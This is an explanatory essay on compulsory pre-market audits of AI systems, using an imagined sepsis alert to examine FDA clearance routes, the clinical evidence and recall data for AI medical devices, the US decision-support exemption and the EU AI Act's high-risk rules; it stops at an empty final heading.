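# Compulsory audits and testing of AI systems before they are sold for high-stakes uses

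## What a pre-market audit is and what it checks

A pre-market audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, the evidence for it and the company that built it against stated criteria. The auditor completes it before anyone sells or uses the system. Governments have long required similar checks for products that can kill. In the United States, a company may not market a pacemaker until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. AI systems now help decide which hospital patients a doctor sees first, which applicants get an interview and who gets a loan, and people can lose their lives, liberty or livelihoods through errors in such decisions. It remains an open question whether the developers of these systems should have to pass an audit first, and what the audit would have to contain to be worthwhile.

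### An imagined sepsis alert

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a sepsis alert. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and delayed treatment can be fatal. The software uses the temperature, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results in the hospital's electronic record to estimate how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, and sends the nurse a message when the estimate passes a threshold. In its statement of intended use, which covers the system's function, patients, users and setting, the company specifies that nurses and doctors will use the software for adult patients on general wards.

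The company claims a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Take 1,000 patients on wards where 7% develop sepsis:

| | Develop sepsis | Do not develop sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 93 | 156 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 837 | 844 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

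The nurses get 156 alerts, of which 63 are right. Although both of the company's figures are 90%, about three in five alerts are for patients who are not developing sepsis. These numbers are not enough to determine whether the system is useful. It could be if the alternative is to miss far more than seven cases, but it could also be a nuisance that trains staff to ignore its alerts.

### Tests, audits, certificates and licences

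Running the alert over the records of 1,000 past patients and counting the results is a test. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains the vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards share for such work. In that vocabulary, a test determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a specified procedure. It produces a result but no judgment of whether that result is acceptable. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the blood test as an example. The laboratory reports a value, and a doctor then decides what to do about it.

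"Evaluation" is a broader term. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it in *Frontier AI Auditing* for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. A hospital that uses the test result to estimate how much extra work 156 alerts would make for its night staff is doing an evaluation.

An audit also covers documents, processes and claims. The ISO vocabulary defines it as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for gathering records and other information and judging how far they meet specified requirements. An auditor of the sepsis alert would want to repeat the company's test, or at least check it, and would then ask how the company picked its 1,000 patients and whether the developers had already used some of them to build the software. The auditor would also ask who decided which patients counted as having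 sepsis, and whether the company ran the same test at another hospital and left the result out. The answers affect whether anyone should believe the test's 90% figure. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on internet policy, says in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that an audit should at least be able to validate what a developer claims about performance, limitations and governance controls.

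A thorough audit can still miss important problems if its criteria are too narrow. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, and so gives no assurance that the pot is safe. For the sepsis alert, the equivalent mistake would be criteria that cover accuracy on old records but not whether nurses see the messages in time or act on them.

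After an audit, the manufacturer may issue a formal statement of the outcome, which the ISO vocabulary calls a supplier's declaration, or an independent body may issue a certificate. The ENERGY STAR label on efficient appliances, for example, is a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency relies on independent certifiers to keep the label accurate. Certificates for AI exist too, but buyers need to check what they cover. The American National Standards Institute's *1st 2nd 3rd Party Audits Explained* lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards against which a company can be certified. That standard covers management systems, or how a company organises its AI work, so a developer could hold the certificate and still sell a sepsis alert that performs poorly.

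A licence is permission without which a sale is illegal, such as the pacemaker's approval. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) describes licensing as certification that is mandatory before release. A developer can commission an audit voluntarily and use the report in its sales pitch. The check may be the same when a law forbids sale until the system has passed, but the audit is then part of a licence.

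### Who does the checking

By convention, audits are first-, second- or third-party, depending on the auditor's relation to the company under audit. In a first-party audit, the company audits itself. Second-party audits, in the ISO wording that the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, come from parties with an interest in the organisation, such as customers, or from people acting for them. Third-party audits come from independent bodies, including government agencies. For the sepsis alert, the auditors would be, in order, the developer's own quality team, a hospital thinking of buying the software, and a regulator or an outside laboratory. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives similar examples from AI, and its third-party example is the FDA examining a medical AI tool before it enters the market.

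Not all writers on AI follow this convention. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts contractors hired by the developer as second-party auditors and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. In 2018 Facebook hired a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess how its entry into Myanmar affected human rights. Raji and colleagues list this as a third-party audit, but under the 2024 definition it was a second-party audit because Facebook hired the auditor.

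The dispute over the word is about money. A third-party auditor in the strict sense neither built nor uses the system and has no stake in the result. A firm that hopes for next year's contract from the same developer fits that description poorly, whatever it calls itself. Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that a reader should look past the label to who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who gets to read the report.

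### Why some fields check products before sale

The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, did much to bring about the American check on medical devices. It went on sale in the early 1970s, when US law required no approval for devices, and doctors came to link it to pelvic infections, some of them fatal. According to Tarver (2026), in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, Congress had been considering device legislation for years, and concern over these injuries spurred it on until the law passed in 1976. Awarding damages or withdrawing a product can't restore an injured patient's health, so a check after the sale is too late for the people whose injuries reveal this kind of harm.

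Products need less checking before sale if the harm they might cause is reversible. Carnahan and Phelps note that a supplier's own declaration is the usual choice where a faulty product would have minor consequences, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can take the product off the market. A missed case of sepsis has serious consequences, and withdrawing the software the following month would not help that patient.

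Buyers are also poor judges of some kinds of quality. Economists use the term "credence" qualities for those that a customer cannot assess even after using the product, and *AI Certification* (2021) includes an AI system's fairness and its safety against rare threats among them. The paper also describes "Potemkin" qualities, which outsiders cannot detect at all without inside information. A hospital that buys the sepsis alert will notice if the software crashes. It will have trouble noticing that the alert misses more cases among patients with kidney disease, because any one ward sees few such patients. And it has no way to discover that the developer left an unflattering trial out of its brochure.

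*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tested how people decide whether to rely on AI systems when some are bad and they cannot see which. Over time, participants adjusted in the right direction, but they still used AI too much when bad systems were common and too little when bad systems were rare. Partial disclosure of quality helped markedly by steering people away from the bad systems, but even with full disclosure they relied on AI less than they should have. Hospital purchasing committees have more expertise and more at stake than these participants in an experimental market. The experiment also tested only disclosure, so it is better evidence for getting information from developers than for forbidding sale until an auditor is satisfied.

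The developer knows more about the system than anyone else and has the strongest reason to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on a company's own safety staff to narrow a review or sign it off early to keep a launch date. They also point out that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage in the market, because a careless competitor can make the same claims for less money and customers cannot tell the two apart. They are writing about the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but their reasoning does not depend on a company's size, so it also applies to a small firm with one sepsis product and investors to satisfy.

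Fields that check products before sale usually keep checking them afterwards. Under American rules, a private body approved by the Federal Communications Commission certifies each type of radio transmitter, and must later take samples from the supplier or the marketplace to see whether they still conform. The 1976 medical device law likewise gave the FDA powers both before and after a product reaches the market. Neither kind of check is a good substitute for the other, because monitoring can find rare harms that no trial of practical size would reveal, while a check before sale can stop common and foreseeable harms before they reach a patient.

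### Why AI is harder to check

The sepsis alert may perform well on one ward and badly on another, whereas a kettle that is safe in one kitchen is generally safe in the next. This is partly because the share of patients who develop sepsis varies. If the alert moved from wards where 7% of patients develop sepsis to wards where 2% do, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, then among 1,000 patients it would correctly flag 18 of the 20 cases and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 non-cases. Fewer than one alert in six would be right, down from two in five. In practice the sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, since hospitals differ in how often they take blood, how they record it and how early they start antibiotics. An audit result therefore applies to a particular population and setting, and a certificate that omits them appears to cover more than the audit tested.

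Software also changes after the sale. The developer may retrain the model or move the threshold, or the hospital may replace its laboratory equipment, which changes the inputs. For the most capable general-purpose systems, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that the finding expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A sepsis alert probably changes more slowly, but regulators have moved towards repeated checks for the same reason. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* calls for recurrent monitoring of the software's performance where clinicians use it.

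General-purpose models are harder to test because their inputs and uses are so varied. The sepsis alert accepts a known list of measurements, and a tester can cover the plausible range of each. A large language model accepts any text, and the same model may both summarise a patient's notes and draft a letter to an insurer. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* concludes that FDA-style checks fit best at the level of a particular application, where someone can say what safe and effective would mean. It argues that identifying the possible harms of the underlying model in advance may be an intractable problem. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on the underlying model, and hold that an audit of a company building on one is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. Still, each position makes room for the other. AI Now wants compulsory documentation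 of base models, including their training data, so that auditors can use it when they assess applications, and Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments.

### The steps of an audit

For a product such as the sepsis alert, with one intended use, the work runs roughly in this order:

1. The regulator decides, from the intended use, whether the system needs an audit at all.
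2. The developer puts its claim in writing, together with the acceptance criteria, which are pass marks fixed before anyone runs the test.
3. The developer gives the auditor access to the system, its records and its earlier results.
4. The auditor tests the system on data from patients who played no part in its development, and compares the results across groups of patients.
5. The auditor observes the system in the hands of the people who will use it.
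6. The regulator approves the system, refuses it or attaches conditions, and specifies which later changes will require a fresh audit.

Someone also has to choose the auditor and pay for the work before testing starts, and a bad arrangement can compromise every later step.

The law requires only some of these checks. The United States and the European Union require a check before sale for many medical devices, including some AI software. The EU's AI Act will extend requirements to other uses that the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives postponed starting dates of December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI embedded in products. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports,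 according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). FDA-style oversight of these models, as discussed in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), remains a proposal.

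## What clinical AI is tested for before it is sold

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and what a developer has to prove before sale depends mostly on the class. Class I is for low-risk products such as elastic bandages, and class III is for devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers. Most AI devices are in class II, where a developer can usually get to market by comparing its product with one already on sale.

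### Three routes to the market

In 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a developer compares its new device with a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. The developer must show that the new device has the same intended use and that any differences in technology do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. It also submits test results to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it declares the two "substantially equivalent" and the company may start selling. The median time for an ordinary 510(k) application for an AI device was 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics.

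A developer with a new kind of device has no predicate. If the risk is low or moderate, it can ask for De Novo classification, which requires its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. When the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category of device, often with "special controls" that every later device in the category must also meet. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) describes such controls for software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows, covering risks that include algorithm failure and false positives. The first device in a category can then serve as the predicate for its competitors, so weak evidence in a De Novo application can lower the standard for a whole line of products. De Novo is also slower. Innolitics reports that the two AI devices that came through it in the second quarter of 2026 took 328 and 485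 days.

Class III devices go through premarket approval. This requires an "independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness" rather than the comparison used in a 510(k) review, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The developer often has to run clinical trials, which makes this the most expensive of the three routes.

Very few AI medical devices go through premarket approval. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Of these, 1,553 had 510(k) clearance, 40 had De Novo classification and 21 had premarket approval (Mesko, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). The 96% with 510(k) clearance reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. About three-quarters of the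 list, 1,230 devices, are for radiology. The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, which MedTech Dive reports as the most in any year.

The list is only a rough count of the AI in American hospitals. The FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in published summaries and device classifications, and its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the list is not comprehensive. The list also leaves out software exempt from FDA review.

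### Why stored records are often enough

No rule requires every 510(k) applicant to test its device on new patients. The FDA says that its reviewers consider scientific, non-clinical and clinical data "as appropriate". Its guidance describes the most common situations in which an applicant may need clinical data, but this guidance is advisory, and the FDA explains that the word "should" in it means that something is recommended, not required.

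Developers can also test software on old data, whereas an artificial hip has to be implanted before anyone can learn how it wears in the body. A program that looks for bleeding in a brain scan receives the same kind of file whether the scan is new or four years old, and doctors already know how the older case turned out. The developer can run several hundred old scans through the program in an afternoon, at no risk to any patient, and compare the output with the diagnoses. This is a retrospective study. In a prospective study, researchers fix the plan first and then collect results from patients as they arrive, which can take months or years.

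A retrospective study shows what the software would have displayed but not how a doctor or nurse would have responded, because the patients' treatment is already over.

### Reading a 510(k) summary

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers these summaries for 691 AI devices on the market by July 2023 and reproduces parts of several. One is for THINQ, CorticoMetrics software that measures structures in brain images. To test accuracy, the company compared the software's output with brain images that experts had labelled by hand. To test reproducibility, it used repeat images of the same person, on which a good measuring tool should give nearly the same measurements. Other summaries rely more on comparison with the predicate, the earlier device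 that the new one is judged against, or on internal pass marks. The maker of a laboratory analyser reported that its electrical safety testing was identical to the predicate's, and Siemens reported that all the features of a family of scanners had met "predetermined acceptance criteria".

In the summary for the imagined sepsis alert, the predicate is an older sepsis alert that is already on sale, works from the same vital signs, and has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 89%. The test set is the records of 1,000 past ward patients. The comparator is the judgment of three intensive-care doctors, whom the company pays to read each record and decide whether the patient developed sepsis, and when. The new alert scores 90% on both measures, as the company claimed. This is slightly better than the older alert, so the company has a good case for clearance.

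Nothing in that file shows that either alert ever helped a patient. If the maker of the older alert also got clearance by comparing it with an earlier device, there may be no such evidence anywhere in the chain. Lin and colleagues warn that small added risks could build up over generations of devices. If the FDA accepted each new alert with a sensitivity two points below its predicate's, the fifth successor to a 90% alert would have a sensitivity of 80%, although each drop would look small. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, point out that the rules even allow a developer to use as a predicate a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

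Real summaries are often less informative than the imagined one. Lin and colleagues found that 24% of them reported sensitivity, 22% reported specificity, and only 6% reported positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. A ward manager would most want this last figure for the sepsis alert, because it shows that three in five alerts are false. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. On a ward where 7% of patients develop sepsis, 300 patients would include about 21 cases, and missing two more of them would lower the sensitivity from 90% to 81%. Developers of imaging software often avoid this problem by choosing a test set in which the disease is common, but the alert rate is then a poor guide to what a hospital will see.

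The FDA notes that the public summaries leave out most of the information in an application, so its reviewers see more than the public does. A product with a thin summary may therefore have been tested thoroughly, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it has no way to find out.

### Counting the clinical studies

Several groups have tried to measure how much clinical evidence supports the listed devices, and their figures differ widely. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, checked every device on the list as of 5 December 2025. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) pages, looked up those trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, and then searched for papers that cited the numbers. They found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve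 devices had results on the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper.

For three devices, the trial's main outcome was one that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. In 28 of the 34 trials, it was accuracy or another stand-in for benefit. The paper's summary describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective.

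Windecker and colleagues started from the FDA's documents rather than a registry. They checked whether the documents for 903 devices listed by August 2024 mentioned a clinical performance study. The documents mentioned one for 505 devices (55.9%), said there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and did not address the question for 180 (19.9%). The table shows both counts beside that of Lin and colleagues, who read the summaries and also searched the medical literature.

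| | Abulibdeh and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 1,357 | 903 | 691 |
| Where they looked | Trial numbers on FDA pages, registry, papers | FDA summaries | FDA summaries, papers |
| Devices with a study | 34 (registered) | 505 (any clinical performance study) | 368 (any study with a stated design) |
| Prospective | 30 | 53 | 53 |
| Randomised | Not given | 12 | 6 |
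| Patient outcomes | 3 | Not counted | 3 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 12 | Not counted | 272 |

Most of the gap between 2.5% and 55.9% comes from different definitions of a study. A developer that runs its software over old scans has done a clinical performance study in Windecker and colleagues' sense, but has little reason to put it on a trial registry. Their figure drops to 53 devices, or 6%, if it includes only studies that the FDA documents describe as prospective, including the randomised ones, compared with 30 devices, or 2%, in the registry search. Poor reporting could explain some of the remaining difference, since 259 of the 505 studies had no stated design and some of those may have been prospective.

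The registry search also depended on a link that is usually missing. According to *510(k) Premarket Notification*, a page from an unofficial database of the agency's records, only 188 of 166,200 submissions since 1976 have a clinical trial link, though many of those submissions are older than the registry. If a company registered a trial but its registration number never reached the FDA's page, the device would count as having no trial. The counts of published papers show how much this matters. Lin and colleagues searched by device and manufacturer name and found papers for 272 devices, over twenty times as many as Abulibdeh and colleagues found for a list twice as long.

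The share of AI devices that anyone has tested on patients may therefore be higher than 2.5%. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed companies' private studies, trials whose numbers were on pages they could not open, and published studies that nobody registered. They would also tend to miss trials that universities or hospitals ran after clearance, which may be why 32 of their 34 trials had industry sponsors. Because they examined only AI devices, their results can't show that these devices have less evidence behind them than other devices.

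A missing registry entry still matters to a buyer. Registration puts a study's plan on public record before the results are in, so outsiders can later check whether the company changed its main outcome or left a bad result unpublished. Without it, a hospital has to trust the company's account. A missing entry is also better evidence that no outcome trial was run than that no accuracy study was. Trials that follow patients to see who lives or dies are large and expensive, and medical journals generally won't publish them unless they are registered, so they are harder to overlook than a test on 300 old scans.

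The figure of three devices therefore looks more reliable than the 2.5%. Lin and colleagues also found three by reading summaries, even though they used a looser definition that included vital signs. Both groups may have missed some trials, particularly later ones, but only a great many missed trials would change the overall result for a list of over a thousand devices.

### Recalls after clearance

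Recalls may be a sign that the check before sale is letting through bad products. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general.

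The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not a failure rate, and the average recalled device had three such events. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year and 91.8% had none in their first five years. A recall does not always take a product off the market, since the FDA also uses the word for corrections that the manufacturer makes while the device stays in use.

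Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures, and that the FDA could require prospective tests or issue clearances that lapse unless the company confirms its results. But their analysis did not adjust for whether a device was software alone or included hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, and found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of those that were software alone.

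Once Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and other features, the link between recalls and clinical evidence became weak. Devices whose documents did not say whether there had been a clinical study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but plausible values ranged from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Lee and colleagues probably found a stronger link partly because companies that sell scanners and other machines are less likely to report a clinical study, and their products are more likely to have physical faults.

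Many recalls of "AI devices" have nothing to do with the AI. Lin and colleagues list low battery life, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that marked images of the head. They also list software that flipped images left to right and software with sensitivity so low that it delayed diagnosis, which are closer to what auditors of an AI system would look for.

Recalls are also a poor way to find the failures that matter most for a sepsis alert. A manufacturer recalls a product after somebody notices a fault and reports it. If the alert misses 20% of cases instead of the 10% the company claimed, ward staff see each missed patient as an ordinary case of sepsis that came on quickly. A low recall rate therefore gives some reassurance about crashes and mix-ups, but very little about accuracy.

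### When accuracy is enough

The lack of outcome trials is more worrying for some devices on the list than for others. Much of the list consists of tools that process or measure images. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that 58 of the 211 devices the FDA added in July 2025 were image-processing software for radiology, the largest single group. The developer of a tool that measures the volume of the hippocampus claims that the measurement is accurate, and comparing it with careful measurements by experts tests that claim. A trial of whether patients live longer when their doctors have the measurement would test the value of knowing the volume, a question that would be just as open if a radiologist had measured it by hand.

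The same argument works for some triage tools, with more conditions. Suppose software moves scans with a suspected brain bleed to the top of a radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, the patient waits about as long as they would have without it. Doctors already know that a bleed needs urgent attention, so a test of accuracy and time saved covers most of what a buyer needs to know. This holds only if the radiologist does not start treating unflagged scans as normal and false alarms do not push other urgent patients too far down the list.

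In both cases, a retrospective test is weak evidence unless the stored data resemble the scans and patients at the hospital that buys the tool and the experts' labels are accurate. This is true even for a tool that only takes measurements.

This defence does not fit the sepsis alert well. The alert helps only if a nurse sees it, believes it and calls a doctor, who then gives treatment earlier than they otherwise would have. Stored records contain none of this. They can also make the software look more useful than it is. If a doctor already suspected sepsis and had ordered blood tests, the alert may be based on those orders, and would count as a correct prediction even though it told the staff nothing new. Accuracy on stored data is also not enough for software that recommends a treatment, or that makes a diagnosis with no doctor checking it. The developer of one such system, for diabetic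 eye disease, did run a prospective trial before sale.

Still, the FDA shouldn't necessarily demand proof that a sepsis alert saves lives before it can be sold. Suppose that a fifth of patients who develop sepsis die, and that the alert would prevent one in ten of those deaths. Deaths from sepsis would fall from 14 to between 12 and 13 per 1,000 ward patients. A trial would need roughly 100,000 patients with the alert and another 100,000 without it to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that difference. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe why even much smaller trials are difficult: researchers have to connect the software to different hospitals' record systems and train the staff, and by the time they finish, the developer may have replaced the version they were testing.

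Companies have little reason to take this on voluntarily. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in medical AI start-ups look for FDA clearance far more than for evidence of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not they improve outcomes. They propose that developers test on diverse stored data before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and conduct outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients once the product is on sale. For the sepsis alert, a trial of 2,000 patients would be far too small to settle whether it saves lives, since it would include only about 27 deaths from sepsis.

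The middle stage is more promising. Among 500 ward patients, about 35 would have sepsis. That is enough to find out whether the alerts usually arrive before doctors have acted, and whether nurses respond to them or have started switching them off. An alert that fails on these points is very unlikely to save anyone, and a company could learn this in a few months, before selling the software.

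## Deciding which systems must be audited

The first decision in any audit regime is which systems it covers. A developer whose product is out of scope never has to write down a claim or hand over any data, so the audits don't help that product's users, however good they are. Small differences in how a law defines its scope can also leave one product covered and a nearly identical one exempt.

### Use, sector or size

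American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, regardless of the technology it uses. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of a program that analyses retinal scans to control entry to a building, which is not a device. Basing the law on intended use ties it to the potential harm, because a mistaken diagnosis is a very different error from wrongly refusing someone entry. The weakness is that the developer writes the statement of intended use, and so has some say in whether the law applies.

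Legislators can instead list the sectors or uses they worry about, such as recruitment. A company can then check whether the list covers its product, and the regulator doesn't have to argue about each one. But a list misses uses that nobody thought of, and it treats everything in a sector alike unless the law makes exceptions. For example, a list that includes all recruitment software would cover both a program that ranks job applicants and one that tidies the layout of their CVs.

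The size of the model or the company is the easiest thing to measure. Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide which frontier developers its audit law covers. Such thresholds suit general-purpose models, whose uses no one can list in advance, but they are a poor measure of the harm a particular product can do. The sepsis alert might be a small statistical model that a company of twenty people trained on one computer. It would fall far below any such threshold, but its mistakes could still kill patients.

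A law can combine these methods and also sort the systems it covers by risk. For generative AI, the FDA has proposed a grid based on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid in principle.

### The American exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, out of device law altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, such software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

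1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body, such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
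4. Its purpose is also to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA applies the criteria to each function of a product separately. A hospital record system may therefore contain an exempt warning about drug interactions and a sepsis alarm that counts as a device. The same criteria apply to a neural network and to a formula a doctor could work out on paper.

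The rule on inputs depends partly on how often someone takes a measurement. A single potassium result in the patient's record is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Routine vital signs from separate visits are generally not a pattern. In one of the FDA's examples, hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen are a pattern even when the software gets them from the patient's record. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two, so a ward could change the legal status of its software by measuring more often.

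The FDA recommends that developers meet the requirement for independent review by explaining in plain language what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. In one of its examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA counts it as a device because the developer does not properly disclose the inputs, how independent the test data were, or which variables influenced each recommendation. If the developer disclosed all of this, the tool could fall outside device law without becoming any more accurate. The disclosure would help a careful doctor, but the FDA would not have checked the figures before the tool was sold.

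Disclosure doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions from FDA regulation. The agency's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it expects to be worse when they have no time to consider anything else. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert, for example, doesn't have time to read how the developers validated it.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

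The FDA published a new version of its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The FDA changed how it interprets the four statutory criteria and when it will enforce the law, but only Congress can change the criteria themselves.

Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave the doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA had also stated that a risk score for a specific disease was a diagnostic output, which made software that produced one a device. The new guidance drops that statement. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not plan to enforce the requirements,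 including the check before sale.

One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The developer can sell it without FDA clearance. The FDA will still regulate the software if it also uses genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction, or if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

The 24-hour case depends on a seemingly minor change in how the FDA treats urgency. In 2022, the FDA said urgency made software fail the criterion on recommendations. It now says urgency prevents a doctor from reviewing the recommendation independently. Enforcement discretion excuses software only for giving a single answer, so it does not help an urgent prediction. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that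 this was why the 24-hour prediction remained under regulation, but added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours would fail. Developers still have no figure for how far ahead a prediction must look.

Lawyers who advise device companies disagree about how much this matters. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, encouraged this reading by presenting the guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger generally favour lighter rules for low-risk software, but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

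By contrast, the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the changes as helpful clarifications that leave most of the FDA's policy unchanged, including its approach to urgent decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them "incremental". The FDA issued the guidance without first asking for public comment, a procedure meant for minor revisions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) suggests that the FDA may have skipped this step because the changes are small, or that opponents might challenge that choice in court because the changes are large.

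Much of the disagreement disappears when each product is considered separately. Almost nothing changed for the sepsis alert, but the change is substantial for a score that predicts heart disease years ahead, because its developer no longer has to show the FDA any evidence before selling it. That change may be temporary, since the agency can withdraw its discretion without going to Congress. Nobody yet knows how many products will benefit, partly because the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate" or "time-critical", as Covington points out.

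### The EU's two groups of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes its main requirements, including an assessment before sale, on two groups of systems that it classes as high-risk. The first is systems for certain listed uses, including recruitment and some kinds of biometric identification. The second is AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. If those laws require a third party to assess a product, AI is high-risk when it is a safety component of that product or is the product itself.

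The requirements for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. Less than a week before the first deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason was that the technical standards telling developers how to comply were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. This is a reasonable argument for a delay, because an auditor can't do much with a legal requirement for "accuracy" until someone has specified how to measure it. The delay mostly hurts people affected by the listed uses, since a medical device must still pass a check under device law.

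Medical devices were nearly moved out of the main part of the Act. IPN's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to move the relevant product laws to a different section of the Act's annex. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that section. Instead, legislators write similar requirements into each product's own law. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement about these products then delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in April.

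The final text moved only machinery, so AI medical devices remain high-risk. Their developers do not need a separate assessment, because the Act's requirements become part of the one that device law already requires. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit where a product law already gives equal or better protection, but it may not reduce protection overall. Lawmakers are also likely to revisit how the Act treats medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to make device law the primary framework for these products.

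### Four products under both systems

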